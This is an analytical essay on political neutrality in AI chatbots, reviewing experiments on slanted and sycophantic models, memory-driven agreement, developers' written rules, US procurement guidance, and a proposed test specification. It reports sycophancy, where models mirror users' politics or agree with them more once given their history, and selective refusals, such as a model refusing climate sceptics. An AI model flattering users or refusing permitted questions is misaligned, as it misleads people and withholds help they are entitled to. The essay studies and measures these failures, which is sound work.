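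On average, 62 percent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning and 38 percent opposed it. People's choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations or stated more objective facts. Convergence was weaker with the more sycophantic version, but the gap in choices was still not significantly larger than in the group that had talked to no one.

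Most of these decisions had nothing to do with politics. A few came close, such as whether to redistribute prize money from a winner to a loser, or whether to support a policy that raises incomes at the cost of inflation. People probably hold their views on these questions less strongly than their views on abortion, so a chatbot can change them more easily. The result still weakens the assumption that any tilt towards the user's views must make those views more extreme.

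The two sets of experiments are easier to reconcile if the effect on users depends on the information in the answer. A chatbot that leans towards its user can make her more moderate if it also raises points against her views, or more extreme if it gives only facts that support them. Reflective neutrality allows both kinds of answer because it specifies only which way the model should lean.

Conlon and Schwardmann also propose that people allow for a chatbot's bias. A user who expects it to exaggerate the case for her side can discount what it writes, and the slant misleads her only if it is stronger than she expects. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. If the explanation is right, matching that users have chosen should be safer than hidden matching, in which the assistant infers a user's party without telling her, because someone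 who switches on a conservative setting knows which way to correct. But Rathje and colleagues' participants considered the validating chatbots unbiased, and people are unlikely to correct for a bias they don't notice.

The fear of matched answers follows an earlier debate about filter bubbles, the idea that social media algorithms trap people among views they already hold. Experiments on Facebook give that idea only partial support. In one study that Conlon and Schwardmann cite, the economist Ro'ee Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that the outlets' leanings changed anyone's political opinions. In 2023, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported an experiment on more than 23,000 Facebook users during the 2020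 US presidential election, in which they cut the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Users then saw more from the other side, but the researchers detected no change in eight political attitudes, including how extreme people's views were.

The Facebook experiments give good reason to doubt that matched answers would quickly polarize a country. People bring years of experience to their political views, and most hear about politics from several sources. But the experiments don't rule out large effects, because a chatbot differs from a Facebook feed. A feed mixes politics with family photographs, and users scroll past much of it. A chatbot answers the exact question someone has asked, and that person may read nothing else on the subject. The experiments also changed only part of what people saw, while a strictly reflective assistant would match every political answer.

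### What happens when everyone gets the same slant

A uniform system does not risk showing people only opinions they already hold, but any slant it has reaches all its users. Jillian Fisher, whose 2025 paper named the two standards, had earlier led an experiment on how such a slant affects people. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Participants did not know that their model might be biased.

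Participants gave their opinion on two obscure topics before and after discussing them with the model. Conservatives usually support one, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Liberals usually support the other, such as the Lacey Act, an American wildlife law from 1900. The table shows how much more people's opinions changed than those of fellow party members who used the neutral model. Positive numbers are shifts in the conservative direction, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

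| Participants | Model | Topic that conservatives usually support | Topic that liberals usually support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Liberal | −0.85* | 0.01 |
| Democrats | Conservative | 0.98* | 1.44* |
| Republicans | Liberal | −0.79* | 0.20 |
| Republicans | Conservative | 0.19 | 1.42* |

The numbers are logarithms of odds, so a value of 0.98 means that the conservative model multiplied a Democrat's odds of a more conservative shift by about 2.7. Democrats and Republicans both often moved towards the model's position even when it went against their own side. Some numbers are probably near zero because people had little room to move. Republicans already supported the conservative topics, and on the liberal topics even the neutral model had moved both parties to the left.

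Fisher, Feng and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare the two standards, but their results allow a rough comparison. If everyone gets the conservative model and asks about a topic that liberals support, Democrats shift by 1.44 and Republicans by 1.42, so both become less favourable but stay about as far apart as before. If each person instead gets the model that matches their party, Democrats shift by 0.01 and Republicans by 1.42, which moves the parties apart. On topics that conservatives support, giving everyone the liberal model shifts Democrats by −0.85 and Republicans by −0.79, while matching shifts them by −0.85 and 0.19, so matching again moves the parties apart. Each cell contains only about 50 people and the researchers analysed the parties separately, so the exact differences mean little.

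An invented example makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that 60 percent of users are liberal, 40 percent are conservative, and every slanted answer moves its reader 1 point towards the side it favours:

| System | Change in the average opinion | Change in the gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal slant for everyone | 1 point to the left | None |
| Conservative slant for everyone | 1 point to the right | None |
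| Answers matched to each user | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points to the left | 2 points wider |

Matching moves people in opposite directions, so most of the movement cancels out in the average. The effects of a uniform slant don't cancel out this way, so it would do more to tip a close election. Matching would do more to drive the two sides apart. An answer shared by all users would avoid both problems if it moved nobody unfairly, but the neutral model's effect on the liberal topics shows how hard such an answer is to write.

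Slanted models also affected decisions. In the experiment's other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. After talking to the liberal model, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Nearly half of the participants sought the model's advice by asking for its opinion on the budget.

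Recognising a model's bias may not protect users from it. In both parties, 54 percent of those with a biased model recognised that it was biased, but their opinions and budgets moved about as much as everyone else's. This evidence is weak because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed the bias. People who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons.

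Part of the difficulty may be that the slant lay mostly in emphasis. In the budget task, the biased and neutral models used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but brought up different aspects of the problem. The conservative model wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one wrote about a more equitable society. Noticing that a consideration is missing is harder for readers than checking a false statistic.

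The experiment probably overstates the effect of an ordinary baseline lean. Fisher, Feng and colleagues told their models to take a side, chose topics on which few people had firm views, and measured opinions straight after the conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also long out of date, and newer models may be more persuasive or more careful to give both sides. A mild lean in a default answer about abortion would presumably move people much less than the models in the experiment did.

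But a mild lean can reach a great many people. Fisher, Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that the American television channel Fox News persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican after its launch in 1996. Viewers who disliked its slant could switch to a channel with a different one, but most chatbots lean the same way.

Hall has considered the alternative of offering separate models for different political views. He likes that no single company would then dictate values to everyone, but asks whether it is good for people to choose an AI that "only tells you things you already believe". Letting users pick their own model does not remove either of the dangers in the table.

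### What changes over weeks of use

People in these experiments talked to a chatbot for minutes, but a commercial assistant can collect information about its user for months. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* comes closer to that situation. After the study's 38 students had used a chatbot for two weeks, the researchers gave their conversation histories to several models and tested separately whether the models agreed with the students more and whether they mirrored the students' politics.

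To test agreement, the researchers used ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers of the forum had decided that all ten were in the wrong. GPT-4o then judged whether each model's reply suggested any fault on the user's part, and the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not. They tried the dilemmas with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points:

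| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt with the profile also asked the model to personalise its reply, which may have caused part of the increase. Some of the effect does not depend on information about the user. When the researchers replaced the students' conversations with unrelated ones of the same length, sycophantic replies still became more common, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

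A model can become more agreeable without learning anything about its user, but it needs political information to mirror the user's politics. On average, conversation history brought the models' policy explanations closer to a student's views only when the model had understood the student's politics. For each step up a five-step scale of how accurate that understanding was, students' ratings of closeness rose by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

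There is a lot of variation behind the averages. In 48 percent of cases, students rated the explanation with their conversation history differently from the one without it. Some explanations moved closer to the student's views and others moved away. Conversation history can therefore break uniform neutrality without bringing a system closer to reflective neutrality.

None of this measures what two weeks with a chatbot did to the students' own opinions. GPT-4o judged the agreement, and although the students themselves rated the political explanations, they were rating texts. The same distinction matters for the other experiments:

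| Study | Exposure | What it measured on people | What it measured on the chatbot's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray | One short answer on each of four issues | Approval, trust and intention to use | Nothing further |
| Rathje and colleagues | A short conversation | Attitudes, certainty and choice of chatbot | Nothing further |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | About three minutes per decision | Decisions, confidence and demand for the chatbot | Share of considerations on the user's side |
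| Fisher, Feng and colleagues | About five exchanges per task | Opinions and budgets | Persuasive techniques and emphasis |
| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* | Two weeks | Ratings of how close a text came to their views | Agreement in personal advice |

Only the studies with attitudes, opinions or decisions in the third column can show that a chatbot changed anyone's mind, and all of those are short. Longer experiments are possible. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people in total, including a three-week experiment. They found that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships. A similar experiment on politics could randomly assign people to a balanced assistant or a matched one for several weeks, then measure their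 opinions again a month after they stopped using it.

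## Choosing a standard for a given use

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have to choose a standard based on the evidence they have. They can use different standards within one product, because people ask chatbots for very different kinds of political help, and a standard that suits one request can be wrong for another.

### Five requests

A person who asks where to vote should get an answer that depends on her address and not on her politics, which is uniform neutrality with an exception for location. But party registration can affect the correct answer in American states with closed primaries, where only voters registered with a party can vote in its primary. A system that ignored registration would send some independents to the polls for nothing, so the developer has to let party registration affect answers about voting procedure and nothing else. An auditor can look for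 failures by entering one address under several political profiles and comparing the replies with the election office's website. Failures include a wrong polling place and a refusal that only one party's supporters get.

Whether humans are causing climate change is a settled question, so everyone should get the same conclusion and the same evidence. But a sceptic who feels lectured may stop reading, and an answer that addresses his particular doubt, perhaps about the role of the sun, might do more good than a standard summary. The system therefore has a reason to fit its explanation to the doubts he raises, but not to soften its conclusion. It can fail by playing down the danger to sceptics, as Grok did in Timoneda's audit, or by refusing to answer them, as Gemma often did. It can also fail by treating climate policy as settled because the science is. Whether to tax carbon depends on how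 people weigh present costs against future harm, and reasonable people disagree about that.

On whether abortion should be legal, the best default is a balanced answer that is the same for everyone, with an offer to argue from a viewpoint the user picks. Timoneda describes the drawbacks of the alternatives: people can quote a direct answer as the company's own position, an answer that agrees with each user may look like manipulation once somebody notices, and a refusal is less helpful. Balance avoids most of these drawbacks, but abortion is the issue on which it reduced conservatives' approval by 26 percent in Stray's study. Many people on both sides believe that the other side's position violates someone's basic rights, and they think an even-handed summary concedes too much. Letting them ask for a viewpoint is a better remedy than having the system guess one.

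People can detect failure on this question only by comparing conversations, because a user who gets a balanced answer can't know that someone else got a partisan one.

When a user asks which candidate suits her best, the answer should reflect her views, but only those she supplies for that purpose. Voting advice applications already work this way. But supplying views takes effort, and someone who has used the same chatbot for a year may expect it to know her opinions already. The chatbot could list the views it has inferred, let her correct the list, and calculate the match from the corrected version. She would then have declared her views after about a minute's reading, although in Europe the company would need her explicit consent before compiling the list. An auditor can keep the stated views fixed and change the saved memories. If the recommended candidate changes, the system is using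 information that the user did not approve.

When a user asks an AI system to "write a speech for my side", it should help each side equally well, as a law firm does for its clients. If the user has not named her side, it is better to ask than to infer it from her party, because the inference will sometimes be wrong. A Republican who supports abortion rights, for example, could get a speech against them. The risk that campaigns will use this help to manipulate voters is a good reason to refuse messages designed around an individual voter's fears, but not to refuse an openly partisan speech. A system that fails this standard would put more effort into one side, writing a fluent speech for it and a weaker one full of caveats for the other.

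### The developers' written rules

OpenAI's early plans were close to reflective neutrality. In a February 2023 post, "How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?", the company promised to let each user customise ChatGPT within limits set by society. It accepted that ChatGPT would then give answers that other people, including OpenAI itself, might strongly disagree with. It also warned that customisation without limits could produce sycophantic AI that amplifies people's existing beliefs. Users would set the values themselves, which implied that ChatGPT would match the views they declared rather than views it inferred.

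OpenAI's later rules start from a shared default and appear in the Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The defaults in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The February 2025 version gave each rule a level of authority, which determines who can change it. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the objective point of view as a user-level rule, so a user can explicitly override it. The February version also included a rule against facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views" and, as McKay notes in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, treated refusing to discuss a topic as a kind of agenda.

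These rules imply that a system should stay close to uniform neutrality until the user asks for something else, and then reflect declared views. A conservative who asks for a conservative answer can get one, and so can a liberal who wants to know what conservatives think.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes rules organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The part most directly relevant to metadata is a new subsection called "consider context carefully". It explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) summarises the guidance as using a person's history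 to adjust answers without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information. Where possible, the model should work the information in silently or naturally.

Silent adjustment is the wrong default for politics, because people can't allow for a slant they don't know about, though it is convenient when a model remembers that someone is vegetarian. According to another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. This supports a stricter approach, under which a system shouldn't decide that a user wants conservative answers because she once mentioned a Republican campaign. The practical effect of any of these rules is uncertain. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production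 models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's rules put more weight on balance between the two sides. In its November 2025 post on political even-handedness, Anthropic asks Claude not to volunteer political opinions and to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude makes balanced information on contested questions the default, which businesses that build products on Claude can adjust. Under the constitution, writing a persuasive essay at a user's request doesn't count as lying, because the essay isn't a sincere assertion. Together these texts imply topic symmetry and a shared default, with one-sided work on request.

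Timoneda correctly observes that neither Anthropic's post nor the December 2025 Model Spec states how a system should treat a user whose politics it has inferred, but both contain rules that partly cover this case. The Model Spec already had a general rule against sycophancy, under which a model should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. Anthropic's post describes training Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A model that followed either rule perfectly would not mirror its users' views on abortion.

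But neither rule covers whom the model answers. A model could refuse most users, give balanced replies to the rest, and still answer conservatives ten times as often as liberals. Timoneda argues that written rules mainly constrain the position a system takes and how often it refuses, because outsiders can notice and quote these. The October 2026 guidance on memories came after the version Timoneda checked. Its general advice against overgeneralising is a step towards closing the gap, though a sentence that named political views would be clearer.

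### What the US government requires

The US government's neutrality rules apply only to AI that federal agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump issued in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Truth-seeking requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Ideological neutrality requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

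The order's complaints are mostly about topic symmetry. One example is a model that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for other races. The order itself is not symmetrical, since the only dogma it names is one conservatives oppose.

The neutrality principle implies a nonpartisan default, but its exception lets users ask for something else. The exception clearly allows a conservative answer to a user who requested one, because the user prompted the judgement. The phrase "readily accessible" seems to allow a slanted default too, as long as the developer discloses it. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or evaluation results. Neither part of the exception requires that all users get the same answer.

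Hidden matching is harder to classify. If a developer deliberately builds a system that infers a user's party and slants its answers to suit, the system appears to break the rule, because the user did not ask for the slant and can't readily see it. If another system does the same thing because of sycophancy it learned in training, the rule does not apply, because the developer never intended the slant. Users have the same experience in both cases, which is the weakness of judging neutrality by aims.

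In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The guidance repeats the exception but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. OMB suggests using pairs of prompts on political topics for these tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

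Paired prompts test only topic symmetry, so an agency could follow this guidance closely and never discover that a model mirrors its users. The evidence also comes mostly from the companies that want the contract. Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, adopted a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA dropped earlier language banning partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may run its own automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological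 content", a phrase that again distinguishes what users ask for from what they don't. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that increases bias. According to the law firm Wiley Rein in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data.

The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo that requires compliance with both principles and provides model contract terms. A company that sells the same chatbot to several agencies may therefore face different wording in each contract, even though all of the contracts are still based on the president's order.

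Timoneda notes that China's rules for generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values", which gives every user the same slant and rules out reflective neutrality. The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models concern transparency and systemic risk, not political content.

### Hall's menu of viewpoints

Andrew Hall, who measured with Westwood and Grimmer how Americans perceive slant in AI answers, has proposed a way to use the American exception. His *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, written shortly after OMB's guidance came out, recommends a neutral answer by default and a menu of viewpoints that users can openly choose from. In his example, a user asks whether the government should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors, then presses the chatbot to tell her what to think. A chatbot that quietly personalises its answers might find in her history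 that she cares about trans inclusion and argue against restrictions. She would not learn that some data suggest certain treatments may harm children, or that several European countries have stricter guidelines. With a menu, she could choose an LGBTQ+ rights perspective or a socially conservative one, and she would know which she was reading.

Hall argues that users' wants are too unstable for a system to infer. People who ask about politics may be angry, undecided or testing the system. He points out that OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable, and that the company promised to rely less on short-term feedback. In his research with Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best.

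He reads the federal guidance as encouraging developers to infer what users want. His reading goes further than the text, which permits slanted answers that users prompt but doesn't encourage developers to guess users' preferences. The menu fits this exception better than inference because the user requests the slant and sees it.

Hall sketches three interfaces:

| Design | What the user sees | Main costs |
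|---|---|---|
| Invitation in the conversation | A normal answer, then an offer of a deeper analysis from a named viewpoint | Users may rarely accept the offer |
| Several perspectives at once | Answers from different viewpoints side by side | More to read, and someone has to choose which viewpoints appear |
| Persona marketplace | A choice of viewpoint before any political conversation | A nuisance for people who rarely discuss politics; users may forget their choice or stay in an echo chamber |

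The invitation is the most promising of these for a general-purpose chatbot because it still shows everyone the shared answer and interrupts only people who have asked about politics. Showing several perspectives probably has smaller drawbacks than Hall suggests, since balanced answers did well in Stray's study. The marketplace is the closest to strict reflective neutrality, but it has the most serious drawback, because a choice someone made in January could still be slanting their answers in November.

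Someone also has to write the viewpoints. Hall suggests that companies could work with political groups, let outsiders publish their own personas, or base personas on the speeches and writings of well-known politicians. Political groups would be less likely to caricature their own side, but they would have an interest in leaving out its weaknesses. Hall tried the idea in a rough web app that first gives a neutral answer and then offers personas built from short instructions and recommended reading. One reader asked why there were only five personas and suggested adding social democrats, Greens and old-school Republicans, as well as a box where people could describe themselves.

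Giving a chatbot sources that share a viewpoint may not be enough to make it express that viewpoint. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, drew on a handful of mostly conservative outlets, but when Brookings tested it with two political quizzes, its answers placed it on the left. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative network Gab, gave conservative answers, but when asked each question three times, it changed its answer on 42.5 percent of them. A developer would have to test each viewpoint before offering it.

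Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta builds chatbots, and a menu would let such companies respond to complaints about bias by pointing to the user's choice. But Hall also argues against quiet personalisation, which might keep people using a product longer, so his proposal doesn't simply follow his clients' interests. The questions he says companies still need to study include a menu's effect on engagement and whether it leaves people better informed.

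### A specification for one assistant

The following specification is for an imaginary general-purpose assistant that serves American adults and has memory and custom instructions. The specification combines a uniform default with Hall's invitation.

By default, the assistant gives everyone the same balanced answer on contested questions. It does not pass saved memories or profile details to the model writing this answer. If the user has revealed her politics earlier in the conversation, the assistant sends only the question to a fresh copy of the model and uses that reply. Questions about voting procedure are exempt, so the assistant can use the user's address and party registration to answer them. On settled questions, it gives everyone the same conclusion.

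**What the user may change.** After a balanced answer, the assistant offers several viewpoints and a box for describing another. The chosen viewpoint applies until the conversation ends. This will annoy people who want a permanent conservative setting, but it prevents a forgotten choice from affecting their answers for months. Mentioning a party doesn't count as choosing a viewpoint. If someone writes "As a Republican, I'd like to know...", the assistant still gives the balanced answer and then offers the viewpoints. Users can also ask for speeches and other persuasive writing for either side, whatever viewpoint they have chosen.

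A viewpoint can change the values and recommendations in an answer but not its facts. For each major topic, the developer publishes a short list of facts that every version of the answer must include. For abortion, the list might include the current law in the user's state and the stage of pregnancy when most abortions take place. The assistant does not argue in its own voice for taking away basic rights that both sides of a dispute agree people have, though it will explain such views.

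A label above each viewpoint answer identifies the viewpoint and the people who wrote its instructions, and a link leads back to the balanced answer. The developer publishes the instructions, the lists of required facts and the test results for every release.

A user whose saved memories mention a Republican campaign might ask this assistant whether abortion should be legal. She gets the same balanced answer a Democrat would get. If she then picks the conservative viewpoint, the assistant gives a labeled argument for restrictions that still includes the required facts. A Democrat who picks that viewpoint gets the same argument.

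The developer tests each release with five types of user, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and scores stance from 0 to 10:

| What the test measures | Limit | How earlier results compare |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average stance between any two types of user, on contested questions | 0.5 points | GPT-5.5 on abortion: 3.6 points |
| Gap in how often the assistant takes a side | 5 percentage points | Claude Opus 4.8 on abortion: about 32 points |
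| Average score on settled questions, where 10 is the established answer | At least 9.5 for every type of user | Grok 4.3 on climate change: 6.8 for strong sceptics |
| Each side's approval of the balanced answers, from 0 to 1 | At least 0.65, with a gap of at most 0.05 | Balanced answers in Stray's study: 0.68 and 0.69 |
| Each side's approval of answers from its own viewpoint | At least 0.70, with a gap of at most 0.05 | Partisan answers in Stray's study: 0.74 and 0.75 |

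The limits are judgements, and a developer could defend somewhat different ones. A gap of 0.5 points is 5 percent of full mirroring. Few users would notice a gap that small, but the limit is still demanding, since the smallest gap Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found was about 15 percent. The approval limits prevent a developer from meeting the other limits with an answer that is equally slanted or equally useless for everyone. In Stray's study, GPT's default answers would have failed because the gap between the sides was 0.12, and Grok's because neither side's approval reached 0.65. The approval figures should be averages over many topics, since balance lowers approval more on abortion than on most issues.

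A result passes only if it meets the limit even after allowing for the margin of error. Suppose the scores for each type of user have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 500 conversations per type, the margin of error on a gap between two types is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12 points

so the assistant passes if the measured gap is below 0.38. If it takes a side in about 2 percent of its answers, the margin on that gap is about 1.7 percentage points, which is also small enough. Testing 20 contested topics with five types of user takes 20 × 5 × 500 = 50,000 conversations. The developer has to repeat them with the user's politics in saved memory, in custom instructions and in the conversation itself, which makes 150,000. That is 20 times the size of Timoneda's main experiment, but a company can automate both the conversations and the scoring.

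The developer also repeats the stance test with a viewpoint switched on, to check that liberals and conservatives who choose the same viewpoint get the same answers. For speeches, readers from both sides rate how well the assistant argued each case. An outside auditor should be able to rerun all the tests, because Brookings found no shared benchmark for political bias and too little published detail about developers' own tests to judge them. If a release fails only because of saved memory, the developer can switch memory off for political questions while it fixes the problem, instead of withdrawing the product.

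The specification doesn't limit how much answers can differ because of a question's wording, since the developer would have to decide which politically loaded terms are equivalent to set a limit. The developer should measure and publish those differences instead.
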